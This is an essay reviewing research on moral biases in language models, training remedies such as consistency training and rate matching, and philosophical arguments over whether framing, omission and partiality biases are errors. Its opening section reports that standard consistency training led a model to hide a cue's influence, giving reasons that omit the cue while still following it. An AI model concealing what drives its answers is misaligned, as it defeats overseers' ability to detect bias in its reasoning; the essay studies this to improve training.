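In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B to ignore arguments for wrong answers, then tested them on five other kinds of misleading cue. Standard consistency training reduced how often Llama followed the new cues on average, but not how often GPT-OSS-20B did, mainly because GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to follow one of them.

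Training also made the model less likely to mention a cue when the cue still changed its answer. Standard consistency training rewards the model for reproducing a whole answer written without the cue, which discourages it from mentioning the cue. In a moral case, a model trained this way might still respond to the word "kill" but give reasons that never refer to the wording, which would make the bias harder to detect.

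Imran and colleagues also note that consistency training sometimes made existing misbehavior worse in experiments by Africa and Mani. The method relies on the model behaving well without the cue, and if it doesn't, the training may spread the bad behavior.

### Matching rates instead of answers

To avoid hiding the cue's influence, Imran and colleagues proposed matching only how often the model gives a certain verdict. For each version of a prompt, they collect many replies and calculate the rate $p$ at which the verdict appears. Each reply then earns the reward

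$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(t - p)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the target rate and $t$ is 1 if the reply gives the verdict and 0 if it doesn't. When the verdict is too common, replies that give it earn a negative reward and other replies earn a positive one.

Suppose a model approves of an action 60% of the time when the wording uses "save" and 45% when it uses "kill". The researcher can use the average, 52.5%, as the target, because neither wording is neutral. With "save", an approving reply gets a reward of −0.030 and a disapproving one gets 0.045. With "kill", an approving reply gets 0.041 and a disapproving one gets −0.034. Training makes the replies with positive rewards more common, so the two approval rates move toward each other.

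Imran and colleagues describe this use of an average, but their experiments always used the rate without the cue as the target. With that target, the method made both models follow the new cues less often and mostly preserved their tendency to mention the cues. It needed only 64 training questions, but 256 replies to each. The standard method used 2,048 questions, plus as many ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general behavior.

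### Which answers ought to match

This is harder to apply to omission bias, because the training has to match the outcomes of the model's answers rather than the words. Training a model to answer both deer questions with the same word would teach it the contradiction that OMIT measures.

Suppose a model always answers "no", so the deer never dies in the first version and always dies in the second. If the researcher uses the first version as the target, the model will learn to let the deer live in both, whereas using the second will teach it to have the deer killed in both. Either target makes the model consistent, but the researcher's choice determines which moral judgment it learns.

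Matching the average rate would avoid that choice. The model would then choose euthanasia half the time in each version. If its answers in separate conversations were independent, it would no longer lean toward inaction, but it would contradict itself in half of all cases.

The choice of training target matters for donations too. If a model gives more to a named child than in response to statistics, training it to give the lower amount in both cases would make it consistent but less generous, while training it to give the higher amount in both would make it more generous.

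For other changes, it is hard to tell whether two versions are equivalent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva expected verdicts to stay the same after trivial edits and changes in point of view, but not necessarily after the addition of lines meant to sway them. Such lines may be evidence as well as rhetoric, so a model trained to ignore them might learn to ignore evidence.

### Training on moral arguments

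In the experiment closest to a direct test, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026, *Consistency Is Not Validity*) rewarded a model for good moral arguments and then checked whether its verdicts had improved. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic works and used a logic program to confirm that the character in each could fulfill either of two duties but not both. The small model Gemma-4 4B wrote eight arguments at a time from the standpoint of an assigned moral theory. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and training made it more likely to write arguments like the winners.

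After training, the model's verdicts depended less on the order of the two options within a question, which is distinct from the order of cases. On difficult scenarios from MoralChoice, the collection from which Lee and colleagues built OMIT, reversing the options changed 14.3% of verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards.

The model's judgment did not show a matching improvement. When the same quarrel was presented from each side, the model still often sided with whoever was telling the story (45.3% before training and 44.0% after). It accepted the assumptions built into users' requests for advice slightly more often after training (up from 5.2% to 7.5%), and its accuracy in matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

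Even the gain in consistency did not extend to arguments on everyday topics. The model's preference between two such arguments depended on their order in about 30% of comparisons before training and 38.5% afterwards, although the training dilemmas had required thousands of comparisons between arguments.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues got a larger gain without training by putting four carefully chosen examples in the prompt. Reversing the options then changed only 2.1% of verdicts, and the model sided with both narrators less often, 26.8% of the time. But it also accepted users' assumptions in 29.0% of advice requests, and it called 32 of 587 easy scenarios unresolvable, compared with 5 under the ordinary prompt. Four arbitrary examples made verdicts almost as stable but did not make the model side with both narrators less often.

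### Training toward a group's preferences

In early 2025, Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace a model's preferences rather than make them consistent. They used language models to simulate a citizens' assembly, with profiles sampled from US census data, and recorded how the simulated citizens chose between pairs of outcomes. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give each answer as often as the assembly did.

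The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on test questions. Its political bias also fell visibly, which suggests that the training affected more than the answers the model had practiced. The main drawback that Mazeika and colleagues measured was a small drop, from 36.6% to 30.0%, in how often the model chose its highest-ranked outcome in open-ended questions.

They didn't report whether the training changed framing effects, omission bias or the preference for named victims. The training can't be expected to remove any bias that the assembly shares. Real Americans favored inaction in Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas and offered more for American children than for Russian ones, so a model that matched them perfectly would do the same. The simulated citizens could also add biases of their own, because language models produced their answers.

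Like the utilitarian instruction, this method gives the model a particular set of values, but they come from an assembly instead of a theory. The method may work well for settling disputed questions, such as how to weigh economic growth against the environment, but it is a poor way to make a model reach the same verdict when one case is described in two ways, unless the assembly itself does so.

### How the training text is written

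Any training remedy also needs text, and how that text is written can change its effect. Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tested this in *Assert, don't describe* by writing pairs of short passages about animals that differed in one feature, such as whether they used moral words. In one pair, the first passage contains the phrase "moral duty" about freeing a trapped animal, and the second uses the word "protocol" instead.

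For each of ten features, one study trained one copy of a base model on 100 passages with the feature and another on 100 without it. It repeated this five times each for Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. It then gave each copy 50 questions, each with two prewritten answers, one favoring animal welfare and one that acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. The two answers used nearly the same vocabulary, so a model couldn't favor one just because it had learned words about animals.

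In the Llama model, seven features of the passages strengthened the preference for the pro-welfare answer. Certainty, moral words and emotional words strengthened it most. Hedged claims and concrete sensory detail weakened it, and first-person narration made no difference. Nine of the ten effects had the same direction in Mistral, but several were much smaller, and the effect of certainty nearly vanished.

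Brazilek and Dunn conclude that text transmits a moral position when it asserts one, not when it only describes a scene. Moral words fit that account better than certainty does. In their example of certainty, the passage states confidently that sensors have detected a trapped animal, which is a claim about a fact rather than about how anyone should treat the animal.

The starting point matters more for anyone hoping to remove a bias. Before this training, both models preferred the pro-welfare answer on 48 of the 50 questions, and most of the training weakened Llama's preference. It started at 0.77 on Brazilek and Dunn's scale and fell to 0.66 after training on passages with emotional words, or to 0.49 after training on passages without them. The emotional passages, which seemed to strengthen the preference, had only weakened it less than the others did.

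A small dataset meant to remove one bias could therefore shift a model's views on moral questions the dataset doesn't cover. To detect this, a researcher would need to train a second copy on unrelated text of the same length and style, then compare both copies on moral questions outside the target bias. Imran and colleagues used a similar control. They trained models on pairs of identical questions without any cue, and showed that ordinary training hadn't caused the drop in how often the models mentioned cues.

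## Arguments over whether these biases are errors

Removing a bias improves a model only if the bias is an error, which is easier to show for some biases than for others. Hardly anyone believes that the choice between the words "save" and "kill" changes which act is right. But many philosophers believe that causing a death is worse than allowing one, and most people believe that parents may put their own children first.

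### What a shift in verdicts implies

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a coauthor of McDonald and colleagues' meta-analysis, has used framing effects to argue against *moral intuitionism*, the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from other beliefs. He counts order effects as framing effects. Demaree-Cotton (2016) sets out Sinnott-Armstrong's argument step by step in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*

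If we ought to know that a way of forming beliefs is unreliable, we need independent support for the beliefs it gives us. A way of judging moral cases is unreliable if rewording a case changes the judgment. Experiments show that rewording changes people's intuitive judgments in many circumstances, and we ought to know about those experiments. So in those circumstances, a moral intuition isn't justified until we can support it with an argument.

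This reasoning works even if nobody knows the right verdict. Suppose that 70% of people approve of an act under one wording and 50% under another, and that the act is either right or wrong regardless of the wording. If it is right, 30% of verdicts are mistaken under the first wording and 50% under the second. If it is wrong, the figures are 70% and 50%. Either way, half of the verdicts under the second wording are mistaken. More generally, any 20-point gap in approval means that at least 20% of the verdicts under one of the wordings are mistaken, because the two error rates must differ by 20 points.

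Most of these errors have nothing to do with wording. Suppose approval is right, the two wordings are equally common, and everyone affected by the wording moves in the same direction. Then 50% of people are right under both wordings, 30% are wrong under both, and 20% are right under only one. The average error rate is 40%, with 10 points coming from the wording and 30 from ordinary disagreement. A framing effect is striking because it shows people contradicting themselves, but when people disagree with each other, some of them must also be wrong.

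The calculation fails if the case has no single right answer. If the act and its alternative are both permissible, for instance, someone who chooses the act under one wording and the alternative under the other may have made no mistake. Even so, a user who learned that typing "kill" instead of "save" would have reversed a chatbot's advice would have little reason to follow either answer.

### How large a shift has to be

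Demaree-Cotton accepts most of this framework but replies that unreliability comes in degrees. Perception is sometimes wrong too, and we still trust it. Sinnott-Armstrong avoids naming an exact limit, though he says a 45% chance of error is too high.

She uses the gap between the two groups in each experiment to estimate the chance that a frame decides a verdict. In one experiment, Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. Among participants who read first about Nick lying to a stranger and last about him lying to a friend, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse. Among those who read the cases in the opposite order, 66% did. The gap is 22 points, so she infers that 78% of people would have given the same answer in either order.

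Across 30 statistically significant effects, most of them order effects, an average of 80% of verdicts were unaffected, with a range of 60% to 96%. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is probably enough to justify a belief until someone finds a reason to doubt it. She also expects everyday judgments to be steadier, because the experiments used strange dilemmas about which few people have firm views.

However, a stable verdict can still be wrong. Her figure measures how often a verdict would stay the same if the frame changed, not how often it is true. In the example with 70% and 50% approval, 80% of people keep their verdict, but at most 60% of verdicts are right on average.

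The gap between groups can also hide changes that cancel out. If 30% of people switch from approval to disapproval and 10% switch the other way, the gap is 20 points but 40% have changed their verdict. McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups isn't the chance that a frame decides a random person's verdict. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore gave the same people both versions of each case. They concluded that the results strengthened the evidence against some moral judgments.

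This problem is easier to avoid with models, because a researcher can give the same model both versions without the first answer influencing the second. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this, a change in point of view altered about a quarter of the verdicts. The models were about as stable as the people in Demaree-Cotton's survey, though on different material.

Her average may understate the effect for the questions that people ask chatbots. She left out experiments that asked participants what they would choose or do, including the disease problem with its 50-point gap, because choosing an act differs from judging its morality. She notes that such questions tend to produce larger effects. People who ask a chatbot "Should I report my colleague?" are often asking what to do.

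Small influences can also add up. If three irrelevant features each independently determine 20% of verdicts, only 51% of verdicts (0.8³) stay the same when all three features change. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this worry and says that nobody had tested how several frames combine in people. Oh and Demberg ran a similar test on four models, though they varied the layout rather than the description of the case. Even the steadiest model rarely kept its verdict through all the changes. Users have no more reason to want advice that depends on layout than advice that depends on how a case is described.

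Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that framing can change how strongly people hold a verdict without changing the verdict. A yes-or-no test would miss this, even though an adviser's confidence can matter as much as the advice.

McDonald and colleagues point out that how much instability is acceptable depends on the stakes. A 20% chance that the wording decided the answer may not matter when someone asks how much to tip, but it matters a great deal when they ask whether to stop a parent's treatment. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes only that moral intuitions need support, not that they are all false or that moral beliefs can never be justified. A chatbot user could begin by asking the question again in different words and checking whether the reasons apply to both versions.

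### When wording or order can be a reason

In *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, Demaree-Cotton rejected her earlier analysis's assumption that a belief is defective whenever an irrelevant factor would have changed it. She imagines an experimenter who makes her angry before she reads a story about wrongdoing. The anger makes the topic feel important, so she thinks carefully about the victim and concludes that the character acted wrongly. If the experimenter had cheered her up instead, she would have daydreamed and absent-mindedly approved. Her verdict depends on her mood, but the reasoning behind it is still good.

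The same could happen in a model. If "kill" led a reasoning model to examine a case at length while "save" led it to approve quickly, the verdict under "kill" might be more trustworthy. A changed verdict therefore doesn't show that both answers came from a bad process. But researchers would have to show that the word had this effect, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

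Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, present a related dilemma for anyone who wants to discredit moral beliefs in general. Either the suspicious influence isn't a main basis for the beliefs, or it doesn't make them unjustified. The choice of verb isn't a main basis for most human verdicts, since most stay the same when the verb changes. But in a borderline case where the verb decides the verdict, it is a main basis, and it does make the verdict unjustified. The dilemma is therefore a stronger defense of moral beliefs in general than of verdicts on hard cases.

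Some wordings may also carry information. *Harms, Benefits, and Framing Effects* (2017), a blog post, discusses an argument by Sandra Dreisbach and Daniel Guevara that the usual answers to the disease problem are coherent. They suggest that "400 people will die" and "200 people will be saved" can imply different causes of death. If readers suspected that the program itself would kill the 400, they would have a reason to avoid it that the other wording doesn't give. *Against extensionality* goes further, arguing that some framing effects, though not all, are rational.

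Defenses like these have to be judged separately for each bias. If a test stated the cause of death in both versions, Dreisbach and Guevara's explanation would not apply, and any remaining shift would need a different one. It is hard to see what a model could learn about a dilemma from whether the options are labeled with numbers or letters.

The lecture notes *Framing Effects* report Daniel Kahneman's view that in some cases there is no underlying preference for the frame to distort, because our moral intuitions are about descriptions rather than what they describe. According to the notes, there is too little evidence to decide whether he was right about people. For at least one language model, the answer seems to depend on the question, since Oh and Demberg found fairly firm preferences about species but almost none about gender.

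Order effects have a different defense. In *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, Horne and Livengood (2017) divide them into two types. In an *updating effect*, people judge each case as they go, and an earlier case changes their verdict on a later one. In a *genuine ordering effect*, people who have all seen the same cases still reach different conclusions depending on the order.

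It can be reasonable to judge a case differently because of an earlier one. Someone who believes in always saving the greater number may read about a surgeon who could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. If this makes her doubt her principle, she has learned something and may reasonably judge the next case differently. Horne and Livengood also warn against distrusting every judgment that order can affect, because order affects perception, memory and deliberate reasoning too.

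Their distinction weakens the evidence against human judgment, because most experiments collect verdicts while participants are still working through the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine of double effect after all the cases, so their question could reveal a genuine ordering effect. They seemed to find one in 2012, but the result did not replicate in 2015.

Even so, learning is an unlikely explanation for their main result. The philosophers already knew the trolley cases, so reading one again would have taught them little. Someone who did learn from the second case should also want to revise her verdict on the first. Experimenters could check for this by asking for both verdicts again at the end. If the two groups then agreed, their earlier difference would look like a result of learning.

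The same check would work for a model, but a model could learn different things. Its training text probably contains the trolley problem many times, so another copy would teach it little about ethics. It can still learn about the user or institution it is working for. For example, a store's past refund decisions show how the store applies its rules.

### Causing harm and allowing it

Omission bias is a harder case, because the supposed error resembles a principle that many people accept on reflection. In *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, Baron (1994) judges decisions by their consequences and argues that people go wrong by overgeneralizing useful rules. On his account, "don't interfere" is good advice for someone who doesn't understand a situation, but following it defeats its purpose when that person knows that interfering would do less harm.

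In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) found that a few participants would accept greater harm to avoid acting. Lenient ratings of harmful omissions were also associated with a belief that omissions don't cause outcomes. If that belief is false, as Baron and those who agree with him hold, the leniency is based on a mistake about causes.

James Rachels argued in 1975 that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself. In his example, Smith will inherit a fortune if his young cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he enters the bathroom, his cousin slips, hits his head and lands face down in the water. Jones watches him drown. Most people think Jones is as bad as Smith, although Smith killed and Jones only let die.

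Philippa Foot described a pair of cases that suggest it may not be an error to judge causing harm more harshly than allowing it. In one, rescuers hurrying to save five people from the tide have to leave a sixth person to die somewhere else. In the other, they can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Most people accept the first and condemn the second, although one person dies and five live in both. Foot explained the difference by arguing that people have a stronger claim not to be harmed than to be helped.

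Shelly Kagan shares Rachels's conclusion but showed that this argument for it wrongly assumes that a difference that matters in one pair of cases must matter equally in every pair. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, if a second, equally good pair supports the opposite conclusion, the same inference would prove that killing both is and isn't worse than letting die. Frances Kamm instead holds that a feature can matter in one context and not in another. Kagan himself objects to the distinction because nobody has explained why it should matter at all.

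Warren Quinn tried to meet that demand by arguing that each person has a special say over his own body and life, which he would lose if others could kill him whenever that did the most good. Fiona Woollard developed a similar defense in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015). She argued that a person's body and belongings are truly hers only if others may not damage them for their own purposes, and only if she doesn't always have to use them to help others. The first condition supports a strong rule against doing harm, and the second supports some freedom to allow it. A critic can reply that someone left to drown loses his body as completely as someone pushed under, so respecting what belongs to him might equally require rescuing him.

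Quinn also thought that cases like Rachels's miss the point, because the distinction between doing and allowing harm is about how hard a harm is to justify. Smith and Jones have no justification, so they can be equally wicked even if doing harm usually requires a stronger justification than allowing it. The same applies to the tennis player who recommends the dangerous salad dressing or silently lets his opponent order it. He wants to hurt his opponent in both versions, so a defender of Quinn needn't rate one as worse than the other.

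### Whether two "no" answers are inconsistent

Baron would call it an error to answer "no" to both versions of a paired case, because one of the two answers must lead to the worse outcome. For someone who accepts Foot's distinction, whether this is an error depends on how bad the two harms are. Suppose she will cause a harm only to prevent one more than three times as bad. If acting causes harm $A$ and prevents harm $B$, she acts only if $B > 3A$. In the reversed version, acting causes $B$ and prevents $A$, so she acts only if $A > 3B$. Her rule therefore has her answer "no" to both versions whenever neither harm is more than three times as bad as the other.

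If $A$ is 10 and $B$ is 20, she refuses to act in both versions. Her answers lead to different outcomes but follow from one rule. She can still say both times that $A$ is the lesser harm, because she distinguishes the better outcome from the act she may perform. If $B$ rises to 40, her rule requires her to answer "yes" in the first version and "no" in the second. It never allows "yes" in both, whatever the values of $A$ and $B$, so it can't justify the answers of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which often said "yes" to both versions in OMIT.

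The principle excuses only some of the pairs of "no" answers in OMIT. Having the injured deer killed means causing its death, and stopping the friend might count as inflicting more suffering on the deer. Someone who is very reluctant to do either could refuse both. But if stopping the friend is only a way of preventing a killing, the principle gives her no reason to refuse. Woollard's defense also fits the deer case poorly, unless animals own their bodies as people do.

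The bias is harder to excuse in the debt case. Canceling a scheduled repayment and never starting one both leave the relative unpaid and break the same promise. A person might reasonably trust her earlier decision to schedule the transfer, but that trust has nothing to do with the difference between causing and allowing harm.

Vaccination supports Baron's argument even more strongly. In Foot's example, one person dies so that others can live, whereas the vaccine's risks and benefits fall on the same child. A parent who refuses a vaccine that halves the child's risk of dying isn't protecting the child from being used for someone else's benefit, so even defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing harm can call the refusal a mistake.

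The models' behavior doesn't closely match the principle either. The models Cheung and colleagues tested favored inaction even when acting broke no moral rule, and they helped others far more reliably when helping required no action. Foot's distinction permits people to withhold some costly help, but it gives them no reason to help almost always when they can do so by not acting. The models also preferred to answer "no", and no moral theory supports that preference.

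Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, criticize an attempt by Bertram Gawronski and colleagues to separate people's respect for moral rules from a plain reluctance to act. The two are hard to separate because many moral rules, such as "do not kill", are rules against acting.

A researcher could get evidence on whether a model applies Foot's distinction as a principle by increasing, in small steps, the harm that inaction allows. A model that does should switch to "yes" at about the same ratio of harms in similar cases, and should keep giving the same answer when asked which outcome is better. If the switching point varied widely, or if the model's ranking of the outcomes changed with the default, it would be hard to credit the model with the distinction.

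### Named people and statistical lives

In a 1968 essay, the economist Thomas Schelling compared how people respond to two cases. If a little girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, many strangers will send small donations. If a hospital will deteriorate without a new tax, causing slightly more patients to die, few people will be moved. He called the lives in the second case *statistical lives*, because nobody can say in advance whose they are.

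Schelling valued such lives by asking what people would pay to reduce their own risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $500 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. On this approach, it makes no difference that nobody knows which of them would have died.

Some contractualists give a principled reason to favor identified people. Contractualism is the view that an act is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably object to any principle allowing it. Contractualists compare these objections one at a time instead of adding them up. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends a version in which we judge each person's objection by the prospects she faced beforehand.

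Suppose that a clinic can afford either an operation for one girl who will otherwise die or a drug for 1,000 people, exactly three of whom have a fatal infection, though nobody knows which three. The drug would save more lives, but it would raise each person's chance of survival by only 0.3 percentage points, while the operation would save the girl from certain death. If the clinic compares individual claims, hers is by far the strongest. Frick thinks there is more to morality than such comparisons, so he can allow that the number of lives sometimes matters more.

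Critics reply that the clinic knows three people will die without the drug, even if it doesn't know their names. Suppose a sealed envelope contains a list of the three. Before anyone opens it, the girl has the strongest claim. Afterwards, three people have claims as strong as hers, and many contractualists would save the three. It seems strange that reading the names should reverse the clinic's duty when the names are irrelevant. Frick's side can answer that people have to justify their choices to one another with the information they have, and that an unknown risk is a smaller burden to ask someone to bear than certain death.

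Neither side defends favoring someone just because her name is known. Frick's argument is about how concentrated a risk is, so a name matters only when it happens to go with a concentrated risk. The argument would apply to a man trapped in a mine whose name is unknown, and it would give no extra weight to a named person facing a tiny risk.

That makes the argument a poor defense of what Raiyan's models did, because the statistics in their prompts described children who were already hungry, not a small risk spread over healthy people. If a $5 gift to a fund creates only tiny claims because it barely improves the prospects of each of the millions of children who might receive it, then each claim is also weaker than the donor's own interest in the $5. The same reasoning would let the donor keep all of it, a conclusion few people would accept about a famine.

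The case for calling a preference for named victims an error is strong when named and unnamed victims have equal needs and a gift would do as much good for either. The error may be rare, however, because the large replications found almost no such preference in people.

### Partiality without a family

Impartialists hold that everyone's interests count equally. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that it makes no moral difference whether a person you can help is a neighbor's child or a stranger thousands of miles away. On this view, giving less to equally needy foreigners is an error whether a person or a model does it.

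Bernard Williams objected that impartial morality can require the wrong kind of thought. He discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams thought the man's attachment to his wife should be enough to motivate him, and that he has "one thought too many" if he is also motivated by the thought that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations.

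Samuel Scheffler offers a more general defense. He argues that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly means seeing it as a source of special responsibilities. Someone who felt no more obligation to a friend than to a stranger wouldn't really value the friendship. Scheffler takes seriously the objection that these responsibilities are unfair to outsiders, who are doubly disadvantaged if they are poor and also lack well-placed friends. He thinks the objection limits how far people may go in honoring the responsibilities but doesn't remove them.

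Neither defense applies to all the favoritism psychologists measure. The schoolboys in Tajfel's experiments shared nothing with their group except a label the experimenters had assigned at random. A preference based on such a label is much harder to defend than a mother's preference for her son.

A language model has no spouse or country, so these permissions don't apply to it. The reasons that Williams and Scheffler describe apply only to the person in the relationship. A father has a special reason to save his daughter, but his neighbor has no special reason to prefer her to another child. A model that allocates aid is in the neighbor's position. If it gives more to an American child than to an equally needy Malian one, shared citizenship can't justify the difference.

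Advice is different because the user does have relationships. If a woman asks whether to spend her savings on her mother's care or on strangers, a model can tell her that her mother has a special claim. A stranger could give her the same advice, since it rests on her relationship with her mother and not on the adviser's. So when Sauter and Schirmer's models became more willing to break a rule to save hostages described as "your family", they may have been correctly applying the moral permission people have to favor their own families to the person in the story.

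An adviser's role can also create obligations. A lawyer owes her client a loyalty that she doesn't owe the other side, and a model might similarly owe its user more help than it owes a stranger. But helping someone differs from judging them. If two sisters each ask the same model who was wrong in their quarrel, it shouldn't take each one's side out of sympathy, because that would mislead at least one of them.

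The models that Lehr and colleagues tested favored products linked to their own supposed identity. Scheffler's argument supports this preference even less, because it followed whichever name the prompt assigned. Even if future AI systems could form relationships worth valuing, that wouldn't justify rating a medical chatbot as safer because it shares the rater's name. A hospital asking about safety would also need an accurate answer from a human adviser who had friends at the company.

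### Fewer biases and better decisions

Dentella and colleagues question whether cognitive biases should be removed from models. They dispute the assumptions that human thinking would be better without its biases and that a model without them would be neutral. They argue that mental shortcuts often give people satisfactory answers, and that how well a shortcut works depends on the setting. For example, a doctor who describes a treatment by its survival rate may know the alternatives and be giving the patient hope.

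Dentella and colleagues argue against the idea that models can be neutral, using the example of a self-driving car that is heading for three pedestrians but could turn and hit one instead. A car with omission bias stays on course, which is no more neutral than turning. Correcting the bias isn't neutral either, since someone has to decide that the car should turn. Developers who keep only the useful biases face the same problem, because they must first decide what counts as useful and for whom. Dentella and colleagues also fear that users, who already trust automated tools too much, will mistake a model without biases for an impartial authority.

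Those who deny that these biases are errors are right about omission bias and partiality, where removing the supposed error means siding against Foot or Scheffler. Their case is weaker for wording. Requiring the same verdict whether a case is described with "save" or "kill" doesn't favor approval or disapproval, although anyone who trains a model to meet that requirement has to choose which verdict it should give. A shortcut that helps a busy person also doesn't necessarily help a model. A patient may find a doctor's phrasing comforting, but there is no benefit in letting the phrasing change the advice a model gives to thousands of patients.

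Another objection is that a model with a bias can make fewer errors than a model without it. This is true even of framing effects, where the case for calling the bias an error is strongest. Suppose that two models each judge 100 dilemmas under two wordings, and that every dilemma has a right answer. The first model is right under both wordings on 70, wrong under both on 10, and right under only one on the other 20. The second gives the same verdict under both wordings every time but is wrong on 40. The first model has an average error rate of 20% despite its framing effect, compared with 40% for the second, which has no framing effect. Something similar happened when De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model on moral arguments, which made its verdicts steadier but not noticeably fairer.

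Contradictory verdicts are at least a sign that something is wrong. A consistent mistake produces no contradiction to notice, and a popular model would repeat it to everyone who asked. For example, a model that always ranked the lives of one country's citizens below those of another's would pass every test that compares two wordings of the same choice. To show that it was wrong, someone would have to argue that nationality doesn't affect the value of a life.
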